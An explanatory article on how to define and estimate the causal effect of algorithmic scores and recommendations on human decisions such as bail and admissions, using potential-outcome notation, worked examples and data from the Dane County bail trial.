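# Defining the causal effect of algorithmic advice on human decisions without a ground-truth outcome

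## The decision, the advice and the missing outcome

Algorithmic advice is any output of an algorithm that a person sees before making a decision in which they have the final say. It may be a score, which is a number or category that expresses a prediction about the case, or a recommendation, which is an action the system proposes, usually by applying a rule to the score. Some American judges receive both before they decide on bail. Universities use such tools too. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys suggesting that roughly half of higher-education admissions offices had AI tools by 2023.

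People who buy or regulate these systems want to know whether the advice changes decisions and whether it improves them. A researcher needs good records of decisions and a sound comparison to answer the first question. Answering the second also requires a way to tell good decisions from bad ones, which researchers often don't have.

### Potential decisions

Suppose an official has to accept or reject an applicant. The official reads the application, sees a score of 8 on a scale from 1 to 10 on the cover page, and accepts. Whether the score affected the decision depends on what the same official would have done with the same file and no score.

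Statisticians handle this by writing down both possible decisions. Let D(1) be the decision the official would make on this application with the score, and D(0) the decision without it, where 1 stands for acceptance and 0 for rejection. These are called potential decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, uses the same notation for judges. The effect of the score on this applicant is D(1) − D(0). It equals 1 if the score turns a rejection into an acceptance, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if the official would decide the same way with or without it. The notation can also compare two different scores, with D(score 8) and D(score 3) as the decisions on the same application under each.

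Only one of these decisions happens. Once the official has decided after seeing the score, D(0) for that application can't be observed. Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, treat causal inference as a missing-data problem because each unit has at most one observed potential outcome and the rest are missing. Trying again later does not solve this. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of someone who takes an aspirin and loses a headache. The person before the pill and the person after it count as two separate units, and the headache might have gone away anyway.

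Average effects are easier to recover than individual ones. Suppose an official would accept three of eight applicants with or without a score, reject three either way, and accept the other two only on seeing the score. The official would accept five applicants if all had scores and three if none did, so the average effect is 25 percentage points. Now suppose a clerk attaches scores only to the files that look strongest, and picks the three certain acceptances plus one of the two applicants whom the score would help. The records will then show four acceptances out of four with a score and none out of four without, an apparent effect of 100 points. The extra 75 points come from the clerk's choice of files.

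If the clerk instead draws four of the eight files at random, the gap between the groups will vary from draw to draw, but its average over all possible draws is exactly 25 points. The textbook illustrates this with 500 simulated patients and a treatment whose average effect is about −0.5. If a "perfect doctor" treats only the patients who will benefit, the gap between treated and untreated patients is +2.17, which has the wrong sign. If the doctor decides by coin flip, the gap is −0.55.

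### Estimand, identification, no interference

The average of D(1) − D(0) over a stated group of cases is an estimand, the exactly defined quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Even a clearly defined estimand may be impossible to compute from observable data. Identification means showing that one could compute it from such data under stated assumptions. *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies* (2021) states that the distribution of the available data must be compatible with exactly one value of the estimand.

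The clerk's hand-picked records fail that test. The official may ignore scores entirely, since the four scored applicants may have been good and the other four bad, or may accept anyone with a score attached. The records are consistent with any average effect between 0 and 100 points, and gathering eight thousand records the same way would not narrow that range.

Randomisation closes the gap in two short steps. Write Z = 1 when the official sees the score and Z = 0 otherwise. Among applications with Z = 1, the observed decision is D(1), and because a coin chose these applications, their average D(1) matches the average over all applications, apart from chance. The same holds for D(0) among applications with Z = 0. So, writing E for the average,

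E[D(1) − D(0)] = E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0],

and everything on the right-hand side is something a researcher can count. What remains is estimation, the statistical work of getting a reasonably precise number from a finite sample.

Writing D(1) for one applicant assumes that the decision depends on the advice in that applicant's file and not on the advice in anyone else's. Statisticians call this assumption no interference. A college with a fixed number of places can violate it, since a high score that wins one applicant a place may leave another without one. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, adopt the assumption for bail hearings and defend it partly by analysing only each person's first case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) calls it questionable for trials of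 decision aids in general. The notation also assumes that "seeing the score" refers to a single treatment. A score in large type on the cover page and a score two clicks deep in a menu are different treatments, so D(1) is ambiguous until someone specifies which it refers to.

None of this vocabulary has mentioned a correct decision.

### Whether anyone learns the right answer

In some tasks, the correct answer becomes known for every case. If a forecaster uses an algorithm to help predict tomorrow's rain, we later find out whether it rained, regardless of the forecast. Experimenters can also use cases whose answers they already know. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Crowd-workers had written the fakes on request, so every review had a known label.

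In other tasks, the decision determines which cases have an observable outcome. A judge who detains an arrestee will never find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The official with the applications would face it too if the applications were for loans, because only people who receive a loan can default on it.

Other decisions have no agreed answer. It is unclear what fact would show whether a rejected applicant deserved a place at a selective university, whereas the missing fact about a detained arrestee exists but cannot be observed. Later grades would not settle the admissions question, even if rejected applicants had them, because admissions officers are assembling a class to serve several competing goals. Lee and colleagues describe such decisions as judgment-based and contested, with no single objectively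 correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes the same difficulty with personal and moral advice.

The distinction between bail and admissions is less sharp than this suggests. Even complete knowledge of who would reoffend would not settle how much detention is worth imposing to prevent one offence. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations in their Wisconsin bail trial may have been too severe, unless one gives enough weight to preventing a new crime. Someone has to choose a rule for judging decisions by their outcomes, and people may disagree about that rule.

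Two things can be missing: the decision the official would have made under other advice, and what would have happened to the person under another decision. Randomising the advice lets researchers estimate the average of the missing decisions, but does not by itself reveal the missing outcomes. Imai and colleagues say that their own first results, which compare decisions with and without the advice, show whether judges became harsher or more lenient but not whether they decided better.

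### Reliance measured against a correct answer

Most laboratory studies of reliance use tasks with known answers. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a definition that has become common. It requires the person's initial decision, the advice, the person's final decision and the correct answer. For example, a participant first classifies a review alone, then sees the AI's classification, then keeps or changes the original answer.

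With two possible answers, there are eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists them alongside an older labelling based only on the advice and the final decision.

| Initial decision | Advice | Final decision | Older labelling | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |
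| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label |

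In the four rows without a label, the person and the algorithm agreed from the start. Suppose the official meant to accept, the recommendation was to accept, and the official accepted. The record would be the same whether the official copies every recommendation or never reads them. When the final decision departs from the view that the person and the algorithm shared, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that it should be called reliance.

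Leaving these cases in can be badly misleading. In the bail data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in about 75% of the cases where the judge had seen it and about 70% of the cases where the judge had not. Taken alone, the 75% figure could be mistaken for heavy deference to the algorithm.

Schemmer and colleagues compute two ratios from the four labelled rows. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when their initial decision was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their initial decision when it was right and the advice was wrong. They tested the measures on 199 participants, each of whom classified 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. Relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance 72% among participants who saw only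 the advice, compared with 39% and 69% among those who also saw highlights of the words that had influenced the AI. The rise in the first ratio was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the change in the second was far from significant.

Schemmer and colleagues seem too generous in reading the 72% as evidence that people could largely tell when the advice was wrong. The group that held firm against wrong advice 72% of the time gave way to it the other 28%, and gave way to right advice 30% of the time. People who switched in three out of ten disagreements, with no idea which advice was good, would have produced almost the same numbers. With highlighting, participants gave way to wrong advice 31% of the time and to right advice 39% of the time, so they distinguished between the two only slightly.

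Most studies of appropriate reliance take this approach. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a design with an initial and a revised decision. Ten adopted the view of reliance that Schemmer and colleagues introduced, and another ten used the older labelling. The reviewers had searched for studies of appropriate reliance, so we can infer little from these counts about research on advice more broadly. A newer paper, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), also splits trials by whether the AI was correct.

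### What is missing outside the laboratory

The initial decision is often the first thing missing, because officials do not usually record a decision before looking at the score. In the admissions office that Lee and colleagues studied, officers saw the score alongside the application. An experimenter can require an initial decision and use it as a proxy for D(0), but the proxy is imperfect. People might have changed their minds on a second look even without advice, and committing to an answer may make them slower to abandon it. So even a forecasting task, where the correct answer always becomes known eventually, can lack what the four labels require.

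In bail cases, the judge's decision determines whether the correct answer can be observed. Suppose detention is right exactly when the person would reoffend if released, and a judge who is inclined to release someone reads a recommendation to detain. If the judge releases the person anyway, the outcome shows whether self-reliance was correct. If the judge detains the person, a researcher cannot tell over-reliance from correct reliance on the AI. When the judge is inclined to detain and the recommendation is to release, the outcome is observed only if the judge follows the recommendation. Each of the two ratios needs counts both from cases where the judge follows the recommendation and from cases where the judge does not, so a researcher can compute neither without further assumptions or a better study design. Some existing designs can recover part of the answer about decision quality.

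In admissions, no correct answer exists for any applicant, so all four labels and both ratios are meaningless. More data or a longer wait would not change this.

The advice and the final decision are still on record, so researchers can still measure how decisions respond to advice. In the hotel-review experiment, people switched after about 30% of disagreements, a rate that can be calculated without knowing which reviews were fake. Lee and colleagues similarly define the effect of advice as the change in the average decision when officers see a more favourable rather than a less favourable score for the same applicant. They estimate it by randomising which of two models' scores the officers see. If officers would accept 40% of a group of applicants under the higher scores and 30% under the lower ones, the effect is 10 percentage points. This figure doesn't depend on which applicants deserved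 a place, and by itself it doesn't show whether the officers relied on the scores too much or too little.

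## Choosing which effect to define

"The effect of the algorithm" can refer to at least three comparisons, depending on whether the official would otherwise have seen no advice, a different score, or the same score without a recommended action. Estimating one of these effects may provide very little information about the other two.

### Three comparisons

The provision effect is the change in decisions from showing the advice rather than withholding it:

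E[D(shown) − D(hidden)]

A court or admissions office deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to know the provision effect, because its alternative is to work without the tool. This effect covers everything the decision-maker is shown with the tool. In the Wisconsin bail trial that Imai and colleagues ran, the judge received a printout with three risk scores, a recommendation about bail, and the age and criminal history behind them. The provision effect includes any change the printout made to the judge's decisions, but we can't tell from it whether the judge responded to the recommendation or to an old conviction.

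Algorithmic sensitivity is the term that Lee and colleagues use for the effect of giving the same case a more favourable score:

E[D(higher score) − D(lower score)]

This effect compares the decisions officials make when they see one score with those they make when they see another. An office can use it to choose between two models, or to find out how much retraining its current model would change decisions. The effect is negative if officials tend to react against the score. A researcher has to specify which two scores the effect compares, because a change from 3 to 8 may have a large effect and a change from 7 to 8 may have none.

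The recommendation effect is the change from adding a recommended action while the score stays at some value s:

E[D(s, recommendation) − D(s, no recommendation)]

This is the relevant effect for an agency that already shows scores and is considering whether to print "accept" or "detain" next to them. The same question arises with Kentucky's bail reform, which gave judges a recommended default based on risk scores. A recommendation that follows from the score by a known rule adds no information about the case, but it could still change decisions, for instance because officials expect to have to explain any departure from it.

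The provision effect can be nonzero even when sensitivity is zero. Officials might read every file less carefully when there is a score on the cover page, whatever its value. Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of a score's value from the effect of its presence, so their estimate doesn't show what would happen if the university stopped using scores.

### Ten applicants

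Suppose a tool scores each of ten applicants 8 or 3, and recommends accepting the 8s and rejecting the 3s. The table lists what the same official would decide under every condition, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A real study would reveal only one decision in each row.

| Applicant | Tool's score | No advice | Score of 3 shown | Score of 8 shown | Tool's score and recommendation shown |
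|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepted | | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Without advice, the official accepts five applicants, numbers 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. With each applicant's own score on the file, the official again accepts five, this time applicants 1 to 4, who each have a score of 8, and applicant 8, who has a score of 3. The provision effect of the score is therefore zero. But the score changes four of the ten decisions, because the official now accepts applicants 3 and 4 and rejects applicants 6 and 7.

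Algorithmic sensitivity is 50 percentage points, because the official would accept seven of the ten applicants if all had a score of 8 and two if all had a score of 3. The recommendation effect is 20 points, because adding recommendations to the scores raises acceptances from five to seven. Applicant 5 is accepted because the recommendation is to accept, while Applicant 10 is accepted despite a recommendation to reject, perhaps because the official resents the instruction.

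If the office introduced scores and recommendations together, the provision effect of the package would be 20 points. It is always the sum of two steps, the provision effect of the score alone and the recommendation effect:

E[D(score, recommendation) − D(hidden)] = E[D(score) − D(hidden)] + E[D(score, recommendation) − D(score)]

A tool that favours some cases and disfavours others will push decisions in both directions, and these effects can average to zero. Something like this seems to have happened in Wisconsin. In the data that Ben-Michael and colleagues published, the judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the tool's printout and 25.6% with it. The researchers knew the tool's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge didn't see the printout, so one can split the cases by recommendation. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it 43% of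 the time without the printout and 52% with it. Where the tool recommended release on a signed promise to return, the judge required cash bail 15% of the time without the printout and 11% with it.

### Four ways to respond to a recommendation

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, sort decisions into four types by whether they would match the algorithm's recommendation if the official saw it and if the official did not. A decision is always aligned if it would match in both conditions and never aligned if it would match in neither. It is yielding if it would match only when the official sees the recommendation, and contrarian if it would match only when the official does not see it.

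Comparing the "no advice" column with the last column shows that applicants 1, 2 and 9 are always aligned, applicant 8 is never aligned, applicants 3 to 7 are yielding, and applicant 10 is contrarian. These are types of decision, and one official can produce all four.

Researchers can't count the types directly, because that would require seeing both decisions on each case. They can observe two agreement rates. The rate with the advice shown is the always-aligned share plus the yielding share. The rate with it hidden is the always-aligned share plus the contrarian share. Subtracting gives

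agreement when shown − agreement when hidden = yielding share − contrarian share.

Among the ten applicants, this is 80% − 40% = 50% − 10%. In a real trial, only the left-hand side is known. Its two percentages give one equation each, and the requirement that the four shares add up to 100% gives a third, but there are four unknowns.

In Wisconsin, agreement was 75.5% with the printout and 69.9% without it, so the always-aligned share can't exceed 69.9%. It can't be below 45.4% either, because the two rates add up to 145.4% and the excess over 100% has to come from cases that match in both conditions. These limits on the always-aligned share also limit the other shares.

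| Type | Matches when hidden | Matches when shown | Possible share in Wisconsin | Share if there are no contrarian decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Yes | Yes | 45% to 70% | 70% |
| Never aligned | No | No | 0% to 24% | 24% |
| Yielding | No | Yes | 6% to 30% | 6% |
| Contrarian | Yes | No | 0% to 24% | 0% |

These ranges are wide even before allowing for sampling error. The printout may have changed as few as about 6% of decisions, all towards the recommendation, or as many as 55%, with slightly more towards it than against it. Even with a larger trial of the same design, we could not tell which is closer to the truth. Calculating the limits separately for each recommendation and then combining them lowers the maximum yielding share only slightly, from 30% to 28%.

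If we assume that no decision is contrarian, the ranges narrow to the single figures in the last column, and the yielding share equals the rise in agreement. The researcher still can't tell which decisions yielded because, as *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) explains for trials in general, the observed groups contain mixtures of types. Of every thirteen cases in which the Wisconsin judge saw a recommendation and followed it, about twelve would have gone the same way without it, and the data don't identify the one that yielded.

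The corresponding assumption for scores is that no official would reject an applicant on seeing the higher score but accept the same applicant on seeing the lower one. Under that assumption, an average sensitivity of zero means that the choice of score changed no decisions, because any changes would all go in the same direction and couldn't cancel out. Lee and colleagues interpret a value near zero as meaning that the choice of score does not materially change decisions, which seems right only under this assumption or something close to it. Even then, a provision effect of zero doesn't show that providing advice changed no decisions, because the advice can favour some applicants and disfavour others.

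### Whether anyone moves against the advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, think contrary responses, in which people act against advice because they received it, need a special explanation. A hiring manager can follow a recommendation that seems right and ignore one that seems wrong, but has no obvious reason to hire someone because the tool advised against it. Exceptions might arise if the manager's interests conflict with the company's or if the tool is badly designed. For example, a tool that recommends the worst candidates would give a sensible manager good reason to do the opposite.

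This argument is less convincing when the recommendation comes with other information. Suppose a judge reads an alarming police report and plans to require cash bail. The printout also recommends cash bail, but it shows a low score for violence, so the judge decides on release. That decision counts as contrarian even though the judge has behaved sensibly. The assumption is safer for the recommendation effect, where the official already knows the score and only the recommended action is new. The main worry in that case is that officials will go against the recommendation because being told what to do irritates them.

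Researchers can test the assumption, because if no decision is contrarian, showing the advice can't lower the agreement rate in any group of cases defined beforehand. In Wisconsin, agreement rose both where the tool recommended cash bail and where it recommended release, but a clear fall in some smaller group would refute the assumption. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout made decisions more lenient for women, so women for whom the tool recommended cash bail would be a natural group to check. A rise in every group would not prove the assumption, because yielding decisions could outnumber contrarian ones in each.

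Wang and Baiocchi allow an official's responses to change with past exposure to the tool, so they need a stronger assumption that rules out contrarian decisions under every possible history of exposure.

### Recommendations as instruments

McLaughlin and Spiess connect these response types to instrumental variables, a method for estimating the effect of a treatment that researchers can't assign. Suppose a lottery offers places on a training course, but some winners don't attend and some losers find another way in. Comparing people who attended with people who didn't would mix up the effect of the course with the ambition of those who chose to go. Comparing winners with losers avoids this. If winning affects earnings only through attendance, and nobody attends only because they lost, then the difference in earnings divided by the difference in attendance is the average effect of the course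 on people who attend because they won.

The recommendation corresponds to the lottery, the official's decision to attendance, and the person's later outcome to earnings. The official's private knowledge corresponds to ambition, because it influences the decision and may also predict the outcome. Yielding decisions correspond to people who attend only if they win, and contrarian decisions to people who attend only if they lose. If showing recommendations raised agreement by 5 percentage points and reduced missed court hearings by 1 point, the average reduction among yielding decisions would be 1 divided by 5, or 20 percentage points.

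The parallel holds only if the recommendation affects the outcome solely through the recorded decision and varies independently of the case, as a lottery does. The first condition fails if, say, a judge who follows a recommendation to release someone also supervises that person less closely. The second fails when the recommendation is computed from an applicant's file, because it is designed to be higher for applicants with stronger files. *Mind the Gap* (2023) notes that a truly randomised recommendation can serve as an instrument but a predictive model's output can't. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore compare cases with the same file information and, in their experiment, randomise which recommendation rule a person works with.

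When a decision has no agreed outcome, as in admissions, the numerator of that ratio is missing, but the denominator, the effect of the advice on decisions, is still available. Economists call this effect the first stage and usually treat it as a step towards something else, but for contested decisions it may be the main result.

McLaughlin and Spiess also refine the classification by allowing three messages: reject, accept, and no recommendation. An official's decisions under the three messages can form eight patterns. The official ignores the tool in two of them, complies with every recommendation in two, and defies every recommendation in two. In the remaining two, the official makes one decision without a recommendation and the opposite decision after a recommendation of either kind. Ruling out responses contrary to a recommendation leaves only ignoring and complying. One then needs to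 know only what the official would do in a case without a recommendation and whether the official would comply with one.

They add that the response to a message depends on the whole rule that produces it. "Hire" means less from a tool that recommends almost everyone than from a selective one. An effect estimated for this year's tool may therefore not hold for its replacement, even on cases where both would recommend the same thing. A blank where a recommendation usually appears may also influence an official differently from having no tool. The "no recommendation" in the formula for the recommendation effect can mean either, so a study should specify which.

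An experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess shows why this matters for design. They recruited 1,083 people for an online game in which each made 25 hiring decisions about fictional applicants. Participants knew the job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Some participants received no recommendations, and the others were randomly assigned to one of four recommendation rules. The "predictive" rule gave the recommendation that was right for most applicants of each personality type. The "complementary" rule did the same but excluded engineers, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway. The two rules differed for only one of the five personality types.

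Participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time without recommendations, 76.2% with the predictive rule and 81.6% with the complementary rule. They overrode the complementary rule in 25.6% of decisions and the predictive rule in 19.7%. An employer who chose the rule with the higher agreement rate would therefore have picked the predictive rule, which led to fewer right decisions.

The provision effect on the hiring rate averaged out to almost zero. Participants hired 67.0% of applicants without recommendations and 66.9% with the complementary rule. Yet accuracy rose by 12 points, so the recommendations must have changed at least 12% of decisions. A researcher who saw only the hiring rates would probably have concluded that people ignored the tool. In admissions, where nobody can compute accuracy, the admission rate would be the obvious measure.

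McLaughlin and Spiess tried to derive the better rule using only data on how people decided without help. Their method recommends an action where unaided people would make enough mistakes. It produced either the predictive or the complementary rule, depending on how strongly they assumed that people comply when they would otherwise be wrong. The unaided decisions could not show which assumption was right, so designers would have needed data on how people respond to recommendations to pick the better rule in advance.

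### Which cases and whose decisions

Each of the three effects is an average, so a researcher has to specify which cases it covers. Among the ten applicants, the provision effect of the score is zero overall because it is +40 points for the five who scored 8 and −40 points for the five who scored 3. Reporting the effect separately by score or recommendation is usually more informative than reporting only the overall figure, but it requires computing the advice for every case, including those where officials never see it.

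Sometimes the source of variation determines which cases the estimate covers. In the admissions experiment, applicants who got the same score from both models provide no information about sensitivity, so the estimate covers only the 73% whose scores differed. Those applicants come disproportionately from the middle of the score range. They are a sensible group for studying whether the choice between these two models matters, but the result is not the effect of raising every applicant's score.

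The average can also give equal weight to each case or to each decision-maker. Suppose one officer handles 900 cases and another handles 100, and a higher score raises the first officer's acceptance rate by 2 points and the second's by 22. The average effect is 4 points over cases and 12 points over officers. An applicant would care about the average over cases, while someone planning staff training might prefer the average over officers.

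Researchers must also choose whether to randomise cases or people. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that 189 assigned individual decision-makers to work with or without it, 52 assigned individual decisions, and 11 assigned whole groups of decision-makers. If a trial randomises people, D(hidden) is the decision of someone who doesn't have the tool. If it randomises cases, D(hidden) is usually the decision of someone who has the tool for other cases but not for this one. The two designs estimate the same provision effect only if past exposure to the tool doesn't change behaviour. Comparing people who have the tool with people who don't seems closer to the choice an office faces when deciding whether to adopt it.

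### When the advice is free text

When a language model gives advice in paragraphs of text instead of a number, the provision effect is still easy to define, because a researcher can show the text or withhold it. Algorithmic sensitivity is harder to define, because it requires one piece of advice to be more favourable than another. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that when a user must choose between two options, a model may give arguments for both, recommend neither, or recommend one with varying confidence. They ask whether a user who accepts the model's argument but not its recommendation has relied on the model, and a general answer is hard to see.

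A researcher could build the ordering into the experiment by having a model write two assessments from the same application, one supporting acceptance and one supporting rejection, and showing officials one of them at random. The direction of the advice is then clear, although the texts may also differ in length, tone and quality of argument. To study the assessments a model ordinarily writes, a researcher could ask independent readers to rate how favourable each one is. The readers should not know what the officials decided, or they may rate a text as favourable because the official accepted the application.

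A cruder approach reduces each text to "accept", "reject" or "no recommendation", which fits McLaughlin and Spiess's three messages. This discards the arguments, which may be what changed the official's mind. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's wording ends up in the user's final text. That could be useful for written reports, but an admissions decision is a yes or no, with no text to compare.

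Advice given in a conversation has no fixed text to classify. An official who asks about an applicant's weaknesses will receive different advice from one who asks about strengths, so the advice partly reflects what the official already thought. Wang and Baiocchi leave language models outside their framework partly for this reason. A researcher could still randomise something that precedes the conversation, such as which of two models the official uses, and compare acceptance rates. If neither model's advice is consistently more favourable, the comparison measures the effect of switching models, and its sign does not show whether officials follow the advice or resist it.

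## Randomising whether the advice is shown

A researcher can estimate the provision effect by randomising which cases reach the official with the advice attached. In a court, for example, software would compute and store the advice for every case before the hearing. A random draw would then determine whether the judge receives the advice with the case file or the file alone. The researcher would record the judge's decision, the result of the draw and the advice, including advice that the judge never saw. Among cases with the same advice, such as a recommendation to release, the researcher would compare the decisions made when the judge saw the advice with those made when the judge did not.

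A researcher who doesn't store the hidden advice can measure only the overall change in decisions. For the ten applicants, that change was zero even though the score altered four decisions.

The comparison has to be between hearings where the draw made the printout available and hearings where it was hidden, whether or not the judge read it. Suppose the judge opens the printout in 60% of the hearings where it is available, mostly the difficult ones. Comparing those hearings with all the hearings where it was hidden would compare mostly difficult cases with a mixture of difficult and easy ones. Comparing all the hearings in each group avoids this, although it makes the estimated effect smaller. If opening the printout raises agreement by 10 points in the hearings where the judge opens it, and an unopened printout changes nothing, the estimate will be 6 points. A court deciding whether to provide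 the tool would probably want the 6-point estimate, since its judges will leave some printouts unopened too.

### Why it is valid to split cases by their advice

Dividing a trial's cases by something that the treatment may have changed can bias the comparison. Suppose a score makes the judge spend longer on difficult cases, and a researcher looks only at hearings that lasted more than ten minutes. The hearings where the judge saw the score will include difficult cases that the judge would otherwise have rushed, but such cases will be missing from the hearings without the score. The two groups therefore contain different kinds of case, even though a random draw decided when the judge saw the score.

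The computed advice doesn't cause this problem. The software derives it from the arrestee's record, and the record is the same whichever way the draw goes. Let A be the advice computed for a case, and let Z again be 1 if the judge sees it and 0 otherwise. As Ben-Michael and colleagues set out formally, a random draw makes Z independent of A and the potential decisions taken together. In other words, the result of the draw carries no information about what the software computed or how the judge would decide under either condition. So for any particular value a of the advice,

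E[D | Z = 1, A = a] = E[D(1) | Z = 1, A = a] = E[D(1) | A = a].

The reasoning is the same as for the overall average, because the draw also picks at random among the cases with advice a. Doing the same for Z = 0 and subtracting gives

E[D(1) − D(0) | A = a] = E[D | Z = 1, A = a] − E[D | Z = 0, A = a].

This is the provision effect for cases with that advice. It amounts to running a small randomised trial inside each value of the advice.

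The argument fails if the draw can affect what the software computes. A caseworker who types in the inputs by hand might take more care when a supervisor will see the result. Or staff might compute the hidden scores months later, from records that by then include the consequences of the decision. In either case, "a score of 8" would mean different things in the two groups. A simple check is to compare the mix of advice in the two groups, though a similar mix doesn't prove that the computation was the same.

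### The Dane County bail trial

The Wisconsin bail trial, in Dane County, tested the Public Safety Assessment by giving the judge its printout for a random subset of hearings. The tool uses nine factors, which cover criminal history and age but not race or gender. It produces one six-level score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with other considerations, such as the county's resources and tolerance of risk, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return.

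Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge had the printout in 948 of them but not in the other 943.

| Tool's recommendation | Printout | Judge chose signature bond | Judge chose cash bail | Share given cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Hidden | 510 | 89 | 14.9% |
| Signature bond | Shown | 543 | 70 | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | Hidden | 195 | 149 | 43.3% |
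| Cash bail | Shown | 162 | 173 | 51.6% |

The mix of recommendations passes the check. The tool recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the cases where the judge didn't see the printout and 35.3% of those where the judge did, a gap that chance could easily produce.

The counts cover only the judge's choice between cash bail and a signature bond. That choice doesn't determine who stays in jail. Some people pay the cash and go home, while others with a signature bond stay in custody because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. The judge could also order monitoring or drug testing, but the counts would not change if the printout led the judge to add monitoring to a signature bond.

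Each effect is a difference between two shares, so its standard error is easy to compute. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate would typically stray from the true effect by chance. For shares p₁ and p₀ among n₁ and n₀ cases, it is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀].

Where the tool recommended cash bail, for instance, this gives √[0.516 × 0.484/335 + 0.433 × 0.567/344], or 3.8 percentage points.

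| Outcome | Hidden | Shown | Change, in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 | 2.0 | −3.5 to +4.3 |
| Cash bail, signature bond recommended | 14.9% | 11.4% | −3.4 | 1.9 | −7.2 to +0.4 |
| Cash bail, cash bail recommended | 43.3% | 51.6% | +8.3 | 3.8 | +0.8 to +15.8 |
| Agreement with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | +5.6 | 2.0 | +1.6 to +9.7 |

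The evidence is strongest for the rise in agreement. If the printout had no effect on agreement, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6 times in 1,000. The evidence is weaker for the rise in cash bail where the tool recommended it. The corresponding figure is about 3 in 100, and testing two groups calls for somewhat stronger evidence in each. The fall in cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond is only suggestive, at about 8 in 100. The trial rules out a large change in cash bail overall, but its results are compatible with a rise or fall of 3 points.

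These standard errors describe chance variation within this trial. They say nothing about how a judge in another county would respond.

### Agreement without influence

If Dane County had given the judge the printout at every hearing, its records would contain only the "shown" rows. In those rows, the judge required cash bail in 51.6% of the cases where the tool recommended it and 11.4% of those where it didn't. Like the 75% agreement rate, this 40-point gap could be mistaken for a measure of how much the tool influenced the judge.

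The same gap is already 28 points in the hidden rows, where the judge never saw the recommendations. The judge's decision and the tool's recommendation draw on many of the same facts, and a long record tends to count against a person in both. The printout caused only the increase from 28 to 40 points, which is 11.8 points before rounding, with a standard error of 4.3.

Some of the agreement would occur by chance. Without the printout, the judge chose a signature bond in about 75% of cases, and the tool recommended one in about 64%. Two people who independently assigned signature bonds at random at those rates would agree 57% of the time. Agreement will be high whenever the judge usually chooses the option that the tool usually recommends, so it is a particularly poor guide to the tool's influence in offices where nearly every case ends the same way.

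Override rates can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making advice seem less influential than it is. When judges in Dane County saw the printout, they overrode 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond. But the estimated change in decisions was larger for the cash bail recommendations, at 8.3 percentage points compared with 3.4, although the trial is too small to establish that the two effects differ in size.

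Which recommendation had more influence also depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. Without the printout, decisions departed from the tool's recommendation in 57% of the cases where it recommended cash bail, but in only 15% of the cases where it recommended a signature bond, so agreement had much more room to rise in the cash bail cases. Showing the printout reduced departures by more percentage points in the cash bail cases, but by a larger proportion in the signature bond cases (about 23%, compared with about 15%).

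Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice, mostly from the United States. They conclude that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they note high rates of judicial override. Both findings hold in Dane County. But the override rate isn't evidence for the modest effect, because a judge who overrides half of all recommendations might have departed from far more of them without seeing the advice. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with cases where the advice was hidden.

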